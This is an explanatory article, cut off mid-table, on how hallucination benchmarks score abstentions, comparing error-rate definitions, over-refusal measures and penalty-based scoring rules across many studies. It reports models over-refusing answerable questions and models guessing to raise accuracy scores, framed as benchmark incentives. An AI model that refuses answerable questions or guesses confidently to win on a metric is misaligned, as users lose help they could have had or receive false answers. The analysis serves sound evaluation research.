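# How to score abstention in hallucination benchmarks so that neither guessing nor refusing everything pays

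## Why counting right answers rewards guessing and counting wrong answers rewards silence

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as true. A hallucination benchmark is a set of questions used to measure how often a model does this. Instead of answering a question, a model can abstain by saying that it does not know or cannot tell. Benchmark designers have to decide how to score abstentions, and their decision can change which of two models scores higher.

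OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (5 September 2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by right answers puts o4-mini first by two percentage points, while ranking them by wrong answers puts gpt-5-thinking-mini first by 49.

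### What can happen to a question

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three grades for SimpleQA. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. Everything else is "not attempted", which includes "I don't know" but also replies that tell the user to search the web and incomplete answers with no error in them. The 52% above may therefore include some responses that are not strictly abstentions.

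Benchmarks differ in how they grade partly right answers. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The reference answer is 23 October 2018. A model that replies "October 2018" has not attempted the question under the definitions of Wei and colleagues. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, lists incomplete answers as incorrect, so it would probably count the same reply as wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test of factual recall, add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8.

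How a benchmark classes partly right answers can change the error rate by several percentage points. Suppose that on 100 questions a model gives 30 right answers, 5 partly right ones and 25 wrong ones, and abstains on 40. If the partly right answers count as not attempted, 25 of 55 answers are wrong, or 45%. If they count as wrong, 30 of 60 answers are wrong, or 50%. If they form their own class but still count as answers, 25 of 60 are wrong, or 42%. A grader may also misapply the written rule. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions, and among the answers that the automatic grader marked incorrect, they found seven that were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for month and year. By their own definition, those belong under "not attempted".

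### Three fractions with one name

If we ignore partly right answers for now, a model's responses to N questions consist of R right answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions, so R + W + A = N. The basic rates are all calculated from these counts.

| | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R / N | 24% | 22% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | (R + W) / N | 99% | 48% |
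| Wrong over all questions | W / N | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong over answers given (risk) | W / (R + W) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong over everything not right | W / (N − R) | 99% | 33% |

Readers can meet any of the last three rows under the name "hallucination rate", or take a published figure for the wrong one.

OpenAI's page divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions and treats this error rate as the hallucination rate. The formulas in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) do the same. Someone who runs a service can use this rate to estimate how many false answers will reach its users. For a thousand questions like SimpleQA's, the estimate is about 750 with o4-mini and 260 with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

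A user who already has an answer from the model needs to know the risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. (Wei and colleagues publish its complement as "correct given attempted".) More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gives on SimpleQA are wrong, which a user who sees only its 26% error rate over all questions would not guess.

A hallucination rate can be a share of all questions or only of attempted ones, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people, as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, and lists an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. If both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 1. For o4-mini they add up to 0.984 on SimpleQA and 0.717 on PersonQA, so they must be shares of all questions. The difference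 is small on SimpleQA because o4-mini answered nearly every question. On PersonQA, the card gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 36%, but 50% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not fully right, including partly right ones. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, similarly counts refusals as incorrect responses and reports what share of the incorrect responses were not refusals. This third rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, which for o4-mini is almost always.

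Jackson and colleagues describe the rate as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. That description is a little generous, because the counts don't directly measure what a model knows. The denominator leaves out lucky guesses and includes questions that the model could have answered correctly but declined to answer. A low rate also doesn't mean that the answers are trustworthy. In their November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got 16 right and about 22 wrong (26% of the remaining 84).

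All three rates favour the same model in the OpenAI comparison, but they can differ on which model is better. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of SimpleQA right and 19.6% wrong, and did not attempt the rest, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 20% of all questions, against 61% for GPT-4o, and its wrong answers made up 21% of the questions it did not get right, against 98%. But 79% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 61% for GPT-4o. If a table reported one of these rates as "hallucination rate" without its denominator, either model could look better, depending on the rate chosen.

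As Şenol notes, the share of all questions answered wrongly equals coverage (the share answered) times risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). For gpt-5-thinking-mini, 0.48 × 0.54 gives 0.26. This breakdown helps identify where an improvement came from. Şenol's method has a model list the information a question requires, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating is high enough. On 817 multiple-choice questions, averaged over eleven models with a threshold of 0.9, the method cut wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions under ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%, while coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%. If the remaining answers had been no more reliable than before, the lower coverage alone would have reduced wrong answers to about 11.5%. So about 1.6 of the 4.2 points came from answering fewer questions, and the rest came from choosing better which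 ones to answer. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to roughly 79%.

### Why guessing pays, and why silence does

Suppose that a model turns some of its abstentions into guesses, and that g of the guesses are right. Suppose instead that it abstains on everything, so that R and W are both zero. Then:

- Guessing: accuracy goes from R/N to (R + g)/N, which cannot be lower, since g is never negative.
- Refusing everything: W/N = 0/N = 0 and W/(N − R) = 0/N = 0, but W/(R + W) = 0/0, which is undefined.

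OpenAI illustrates guessing with a stranger's birthday. A model that names a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while one that says "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. Across a thousand unknown birthdays, the guesser gets about three right and 997 wrong, and accuracy counts only the right ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by comparing two models that are alike except that one signals its uncertainty and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher whenever only right answers earn points and nothing else changes the score.

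The same arithmetic shows how little o4-mini's two-point lead means. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the 52 questions in every hundred where it abstained, and got only three of them right, it would have finished with 25 right answers and 75 wrong ones. That would have put it ahead on accuracy, with as many wrong answers as o4-mini. There is some evidence that it could have done this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that the model, which they call GPT-5-mini, becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt states how answers will be scored. The original gap seems to have reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge.

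Their 2026 paper also includes an experiment on how this affects a developer's choices. They had each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with an abstention if they did not. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for all four models, so a team that selects models by accuracy would have to reject the method.

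Counting only wrong answers rewards abstention instead. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for safety testing, scores SimpleQA as the percentage of responses that are either correct or appropriately acknowledge uncertainty. If every abstention qualifies, the score is 100% minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. On OpenAI's figures, o4-mini would score 25% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 74%, while a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would score 100%. Measuring wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined has the same defect.

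Risk is undefined for a model that never answers, so it doesn't reward refusing every question. But a model can get a risk of zero by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the other 4,325, which gives it a coverage of 0.02%.

The rates can mislead even when a model doesn't go to that extreme. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini still gave its 26 wrong answers per hundred questions but withheld 10 of its 22 right ones. It would be less useful, yet its wrong answers would stay at 26% of all questions and would fall from 33% to 30% of the questions it didn't get right. Only the risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, would get worse, rising from 54% to 68%. Benchmark designers respond with error penalties, which deduct points for wrong answers, or with composite scores, which combine several rates. How well either works depends on the numbers used.

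### Abstaining too often, and refusing for other reasons

A benchmark can measure unnecessary silence directly by reporting the over-refusal rate, which is the fraction of answerable questions on which the model abstains. A question is answerable if it has a correct answer that the model can give using only what the test allows. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists this fraction as the "over-conservativeness score", and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) computes it as false refusals divided by the number of questions the model should answer.

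Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the over-refusal rate on that test equals the abstention rate, which is 1% for o4-mini and 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The rate measures what a user misses compared with a model that knows everything, so the 52% does not mean that gpt-5-thinking-mini knew those answers and withheld them. Some of its abstentions were surely better than the answers it would have given instead.

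Abstention rates also depend on both the model and the test. Based on the figures in OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 2% of SimpleQA questions and 31% of PersonQA questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a knowledge graph, the same model declined 56%. GPT-5-Mini declined 50% there, close to its rate on SimpleQA. These tests differ in their prompts and graders as well as their questions, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor affects the rates.

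In safety research, "over-refusal" instead means declining harmless requests because they look dangerous, which test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) recounts. The two senses reflect two reasons for not answering: the model cannot answer, or it should not. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into these groups, and Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched pairs of prompts to separate them. One of their templates asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should say that there is no number to know. If the person is real and the number private, the model should decline whether or not it knows the number, and this reply can look almost the same as the first.

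Here, abstention means only answering "I don't know" or "I can't tell". Some papers use the term more broadly. Wen and colleagues include refusals on grounds of harm, and the grading prompt in *Cortex* puts "does not know" and "refuses to answer" into one class. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) train a model with "I cannot comply" and "I do not know" as interchangeable examples of abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), by contrast, uses separate test suites for the two behaviours, on the ground that their causes differ.

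It is safer for a hallucination benchmark to count policy refusals separately from admissions of not knowing, because merging the two distorts the rates. Suppose that 10 of every 100 questions concern private individuals, and that a model with o4-mini's results declines those ten on policy grounds instead of answering them wrongly. The share of wrong answers among its responses that are not correct falls from 99% to 86%, although the model is no better at recognising what it does not know.

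## Choosing the questions: which ones should be answered and which refused

A model can have good reason to say "I don't know" either because nobody could answer the question from what the test provides, or because somebody could but this model can't. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call the first case data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. A user would reword the question in the first case and turn to a search engine or a stronger model in the second. For a benchmark designer, the main difference is that only the first kind of question can have the same label for every model.

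### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions a model should refuse into six groups. Some have no known answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. Some rest on a false premise, like the paper's example of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a question that asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The other three groups are questions whose meaning is unclear, questions of opinion, and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training data ended.

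Fixed labels for questions in that last group can become outdated. For FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions on current affairs, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the reference answers of 28 October 2024 with those of 18 December 2024. They marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed, because the change came too late for the models they were testing. A model trained in 2026 may well know the December answer but would lose credit for giving it. A designer can leave such questions out or label them according to each model's training cut-off.

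### Estimating what one model knows

Whether a model can answer an answerable question depends on the model, so Ren and colleagues don't label this in advance. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. They prompt the model to answer, or to output "Data Uncertain" if the question has no single answer, or "Model Uncertain" if it can't answer the question. Whenever a model fails to answer an answerable question correctly, they treat "Model Uncertain" as the right label for that model on that question.

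This rule can't detect needless abstention. If a model outputs "Model Uncertain" on a question that it could have solved, it has still failed to answer correctly, so the label counts as right. On the knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 32.3% correctly and scored 29.0 out of 100 for recognising its own limits, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 8.3% correctly and scored 67.4. The score combines how many of its failures a model flagged with how reliable its flags were. We can't tell from these figures whether Claude Sonnet 4 is better at recognising what it doesn't know or declined questions that it could have answered.

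To find out whether a model knows an answer, a tester has to get it to try. One way is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied this check to SimpleQA in 2026, with two answers per question. Another way is to ask for the same fact in different words. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, combined the two to remove from a training set the claims that the model didn't already know. For each claim, a second model wrote five questions, and the model under study answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 79.4% of the claims that called for factual knowledge counted as known.

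Whether a claim counts as known depends on where the tester sets the cut-off. Under Becker and colleagues' rule, a claim can count as known when two of the ten answers support it and four contradict it. That may be fine for cleaning training data, where a few contradictions often come from badly worded questions. In a benchmark, the same cut-off would determine which abstentions count as over-refusals.

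A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) presents a gate that blocks answers that seem poorly supported. The gate averages three scores, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers, agreement with the answer to a rephrased question, and overlap with any text supplied in the prompt. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. Ten of the test questions came with two sources that contradicted each other, so the model should have abstained. For each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through wrongly confident answers on seven of the ten, because the model kept choosing the same source. Ten questions is a very small sample, but a model that has learned a common misconception would probably pass the same checks. Agreement among repeated answers is also uninformative at temperature zero, a setting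 that removes the randomness from a model's output, because the answers will match whether or not they are right.

A tester has to repeat all this for every new model, so the method is useful for studying a particular model but can't supply a fixed answer key.

### What a test with only unanswerable questions misses

Only unanswerable questions have a label that holds for all models, so a benchmark could use them alone. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asks models about more than 60,000 things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made up names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining pieces of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion words and word fragments. Their hallucination rate is the share of queries on which the model does not abstain, because they count any information about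 a non-existent thing as false.

Among the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set, Gemma 3 12B had the highest rate, 73.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 7.3%. Because the rate counts only wrong answers, a program that refused everything would get a perfect 0%, and a model that abstains often in general looks better than it should. Jung and Gonen checked for this by also asking about common real concepts. The three models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts.

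That check covered only eight models, so another of their findings remains hard to interpret. When they asked what an invented term meant, Llama 3 70B made up a meaning 50.9% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model may be worse at spotting invented terms, or it may abstain less often on all questions. We would need its abstention rate on real concepts to tell.

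The same problem arises if a test has answerable questions but labels them all "should abstain". Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and left the field for supporting text empty. Every abstention counted as correct and every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. With ordinary prompting, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered every question, which gave each a hallucination rate of 100%. When the prompt told them to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The gate produced 98 to 100 abstentions.

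Hintsanen presents these figures as a measure of how well each method enforces abstention, not of factual accuracy. That reading is right, since refusing everything would also score 100%. The empty field also helps the gate because it makes the overlap signal always zero, so the other two signals must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2 before any answer, even a true one, gets through.

Adding a few answerable questions does little to lower the score for refusing everything. Hintsanen's main test has 50 questions, 10 of them answerable, and its accuracy figure counts both right answers and right abstentions, so refusing everything would score 80%. The three models scored 50% to 70% without any abstention method. With the gate alone they scored 76% to 82%, about the same as refusing everything. Only the methods that told the model to abstain did clearly better, at 94% to 98%.

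### Matched pairs

A better test includes answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones as closely as possible. Kirichenko and colleagues built pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the maths parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects). They used a text-matching rule to find problems that give information before the final question, then paired each original with a copy that leaves that information out. For example, "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 15. How many rolls are left?" would become "How many rolls are left?" The model should answer 9 to the first and point out what is missing from the second.

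If a benchmark pairs each answerable question with a version missing the context needed to answer it, the designer can give credit only when the model answers the first correctly and refuses the second. Refusing everything then scores zero, and so does answering everything. If the versions are scored separately, refusing everything earns half the points. Either way, each version needs its own conversation, because a model that sees both can easily tell which one is missing context.

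The full AbstentionBench combines these three sets with 17 others and has more than 35,000 prompts. Its main measure is how often a model abstains when it should. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made little difference. Averaged over the datasets, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions that called for abstention.

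Training a model to reason at length before answering made a much larger difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning version) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
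| s1.1 32B (reasoning version) | 80% | 43% |

After reasoning training, abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points while accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points. A test with only answerable questions would have shown only the gain in accuracy. The reasoning models often invented context that was missing from the questions, and sometimes they gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

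These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and other results are mixed on whether reasoning makes abstention worse. In tests by Jung and Gonen, GPT-OSS-20B invented a date of origin for 55.0% of non-existent terms at its low reasoning setting, but for 30.5% at the medium one.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes subtler changes than removing the whole context, and controls how severe they are. It starts with a question and a passage that answers it, then uses a language model to introduce a flaw into one or both, following one of 176 instructions. The instructions cover six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion or prediction where the passage gives only facts. Each flaw comes in three intensities. A competent model should still answer at the lowest intensity, but should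 refuse and name the flaw at the other two.

Four models wrote the damaged versions and checked one another's work, and a version entered the test only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 items with one passage each, drawn from Natural Questions (a collection of Google search queries), and 1,506 items with several documents each. For the first set, Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly before the damage, so if one of these models failed on the damaged version, the damage was probably the cause.

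On the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the items it should have answered. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked it very highly. Across all the models, those that wrongly answered fewer items tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78).

GPT-4o rarely over-refused in AbstentionBench. In most of the benchmark's datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were on questions that called for them. The difference from RefusalBench has at least two likely causes. The answerable questions in RefusalBench contain small flaws, while many of those in AbstentionBench are original questions with nothing removed. RefusalBench also gives the model a list of refusal codes to choose from, which may encourage it to use them. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret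 without knowing how closely the answerable questions resemble the unanswerable ones.

Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as accurate only if the model gives the right reason. The best results by that standard were 73.0% on the single-passage set (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% on the multi-document set (DeepSeek-R1). The standard is stricter than most hallucination benchmarks need. On single-passage items with the wrong level of detail, the models answered only 6% of the time on average, but they named the expected reason just 8% of the time, usually choosing "missing information" instead. That label seems to fit one of the paper's own examples, a request for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. It makes sense to score the decision to abstain separately from the reason given.

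### What share should be unanswerable

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can decide which model wins. Suppose a test's score is the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or rightly abstains on. A guesser answers everything and gets 70% of the answerable questions right, while a careful model gets 60% of them right and abstains on 70% of the unanswerable ones. The guesser scores higher only if more than 87.5% of the questions are answerable.

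| Share of unanswerable questions | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Guesser | 63% | 35% | 14% | 0% |
| Careful model | 61% | 65% | 68% | 70% |

The careful model ranks first only if between 12.5% and about 67% of the questions are unanswerable. Models should refuse about 67% of the items in Muhamed and colleagues' single-passage set and 70% in their other set. Muhamed and colleagues keep this mix from affecting their results by reporting answerable and unanswerable items separately. A designer who wants one number can average the two rates, which gives the same result as if half the questions were unanswerable, whatever the actual mix.

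The share of unanswerable questions also affects precision, the fraction of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. If a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, its precision is 86% when half the questions are unanswerable, 98% when nine in ten are, and 40% when one in ten is. High precision may therefore reflect the mix of questions more than the model's judgement.

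An even split between answerable and unanswerable questions is a sensible default because it measures the refusal rate on each about equally well. If only 100 of 1,000 questions are answerable, a measured over-refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 500 answerable questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. Hintsanen reports that GPT-4o abstained on 10% of answerable questions when told to abstain if it lacked evidence, but that is one abstention in ten questions.

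Unanswerable questions probably don't make up half of what real users ask. To predict how a model will do in a particular service, an evaluator can still use an evenly split test to measure its rates on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, then weight each rate by the share of that kind of question the service receives.

Training on a benchmark's questions, or on similar ones, may also teach a model how often to abstain. Suppose a vague pronoun appears in 60% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones. In an evenly split test, a question with such a pronoun has a 75% chance of being unanswerable, so abstaining is usually right. If only 10% of real users' questions are unanswerable, the chance falls to 25%, and a model that has learned to abstain on such questions will be wrong to do so three times out of four.

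Developers can train a model this way without intending to cheat. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the developers of the Tülu models trained them on part of CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies some of the questions in AbstentionBench. Newly generated items prevent a model from memorising the test, but Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their generator to produce training data. Keeping some questions private and changing the mix between releases would make it harder to learn. Closely matched pairs would also help, since the two versions share most of their wording.

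### When the label is wrong

Label errors lower the scores of the best models most. If 7 of 100 "unanswerable" questions do have an answer, a perfect model loses seven points, while a program that refuses everything still scores 100. An expert checked a sample of 180 items from each RefusalBench set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items. Some rejected items may have been labeled correctly, but differences of a few points between the best models on such a test may not mean much.

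Removing the context doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues considered a version of Natural Questions in which some questions lacked the passage needed to answer them. They dropped it after finding that many of the questions made sense on their own and that a model could answer them without the passage. The single-passage set of Muhamed and colleagues also comes from Natural Questions, so a model may give an answer it learned in training that the damaged passage no longer supports. The prompt must state whether the model may use what it learned in training, because that determines whether the question is answerable.

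Labels of "answerable" can be wrong too. As an example of a clear question, Muhamed and colleagues ask when the East India Company took control of India. According to the passage, the company gained a foothold there in 1611, which is also the reference answer. But gaining a foothold isn't the same as taking control, so a model could reasonably reply that the passage doesn't give the date. The benchmark would count that reply as an over-refusal.

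An invented name may turn out to mean something. One of Jung and Gonen's "non-existent" terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so it is sensible for a model to explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, but their metric would count that answer as a hallucination. They acknowledge that a name missing from their text collection may still exist, especially if somebody coined it after 2023.

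Before publishing a test, its designers can have people try to answer the "unanswerable" questions with everything the model is allowed to use. They should also look closely at any question to which several strong models independently give the same answer, because the label may be wrong, although the models may instead share a misconception.

### Answerable questions beyond a model's reach

A test with only two labels, "should answer" and "should abstain", counts every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even if the model would have answered wrongly.

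In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and something in between for abstaining. They did not tell the models which problems were too hard. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems. A two-label test would count all of these abstentions as over-refusals, even though abstaining removed about 70 wrong answers for every 3 right ones.

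Benchmark designers can avoid most of this unfairness by using only original questions that all the tested models can answer, as Muhamed and colleagues did for their single-passage set. A model that abstains on a slightly changed version of a question it has just answered is probably too cautious. But this filter also removes every question that is too hard for the models, so the test can't measure whether they recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

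A benchmark that covers both reasons for abstaining therefore needs a third group of questions. These are hard but have an answer, and they carry no label for whether a particular model should attempt them. On these questions, a right answer should score more than an abstention, and an abstention more than a wrong answer. The designer still has to choose the size of those two gaps.

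## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

A simple scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering and nothing from abstaining. Answering therefore pays when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, because one wrong answer cancels out three right ones.

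| Error penalty L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Expected score from answering when 60% sure | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

When the penalty L for a wrong answer is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and a guess can raise it but never lower it. When L is 1, the score is the net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. A designer can also start from t, the confidence above which a model should answer, and calculate L = t / (1 − t). If a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, the penalty is 4.

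The score over a whole test is (R − L × W) / N, where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers, L is the penalty for each wrong answer, and N is the number of questions. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini had two more right answers per hundred questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but 49 more wrong ones, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points. With L = 1, o4-mini scores −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

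Both models would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. A model's total is positive only if the share of its answers that are right is above t. At L = 1, t is 50%, and the two models got 24% and 46% of their answers right.

A positive total doesn't prove that a model abstains well. Suppose L = 3 and a model answers 100 questions, getting 95% of the 60 easier ones right and 55% of the 40 harder ones. It scores 79 − 3 × 21 = 16 points. If it had abstained on the harder questions, it would have scored 57 − 3 × 3 = 48.

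### Rewarding abstentions instead

A designer can get the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and gets t by abstaining, so it should answer when p is above t. For example, if an abstention is worth 0.75 points, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version in their 2026 experiments because it is easier to understand.

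Subtracting t for each question and then dividing by 1 − t converts a reward score into a penalty score. On 100 questions, a model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions scores 40 − 60 = −20 with a penalty of 3. With a reward of 0.75 for each abstention, it scores 40 + 30 = 70, which converts to (70 − 75) / 0.25 = −20. The two versions always rank models in the same order, but a reward score of 70 out of 100 sounds decent even though a model could get 75 by never answering.

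This equivalence holds only if every question has the same threshold. Suppose a test has 100 low-stakes questions with L = 1 (t = 0.5) and 100 high-stakes questions with L = 9 (t = 0.9).

| | Low-stakes questions | High-stakes questions | Total with penalties | Total with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 right, 20 wrong | 40 right, 6 wrong | 26 | 158.6 |
| Model B | 50 right, 25 wrong | 30 right, 3 wrong | 28 | 152.8 |

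Model B wins under the penalty version, while model A wins under the reward version. Under the penalty version, a wrong answer to a high-stakes question loses nine times as many points, compared with abstaining, as a wrong answer to a low-stakes one. Under the reward version, it loses only 1.8 times as many (0.9 points against 0.5). If the designer chose the penalties to reflect real differences in harm, the penalty version preserves those differences.

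### An older rule, and a problem with exams

Kalai and colleagues call error penalties a classic approach and cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on errors and rejections in recognition systems. Chow's rule is that a classifier should reject an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. If a right answer is worth a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, the threshold is (b − c) / (a − c), and both scoring versions above are special cases.

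Some multiple-choice exams use the same idea. With five options per question, a penalty of a quarter of a point gives blind guessing an expected score of zero, since 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. With four options, the penalty has to be a third of a point. These penalties remove the expected gain from blind guessing, but the confidence threshold is only 20% or 25%, so candidates should still answer many questions they will probably get wrong.

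Penalty marking also measures a candidate's willingness to take risks. Suppose two candidates can each rule out two of the five options on twelve questions, but can't choose between the other three. Guessing is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point per question on average. A candidate who guesses on all twelve can expect two more points than one who leaves them blank, although both know the same amount.

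Language models can differ in this way too, because training leaves each model with some tendency to answer or to abstain. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, the score depends partly on how well this tendency happens to suit the designer's choice of L.

### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rule with the question, whereas closed rubrics leave it out. For the net score, the model could be told that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, it could be told that only right answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

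They want to add such instructions to well-known benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, because developers focus more on the well-known ones. They reviewed ten evaluations from prominent leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to rate responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly false answer, which in effect makes the error penalty negative.

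Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics in February 2026 as part of their SimpleQA experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment used a consistency check that turns an answer into an abstention if the model's two attempts disagree. The baseline was the average score of the two answers without this check. They ran the test with a closed rubric and with open rubrics for L = 0, 1, 3 and 9, phrased as rewards for abstaining. The table gives the scores without and with the check, converted to the penalty scale.

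| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
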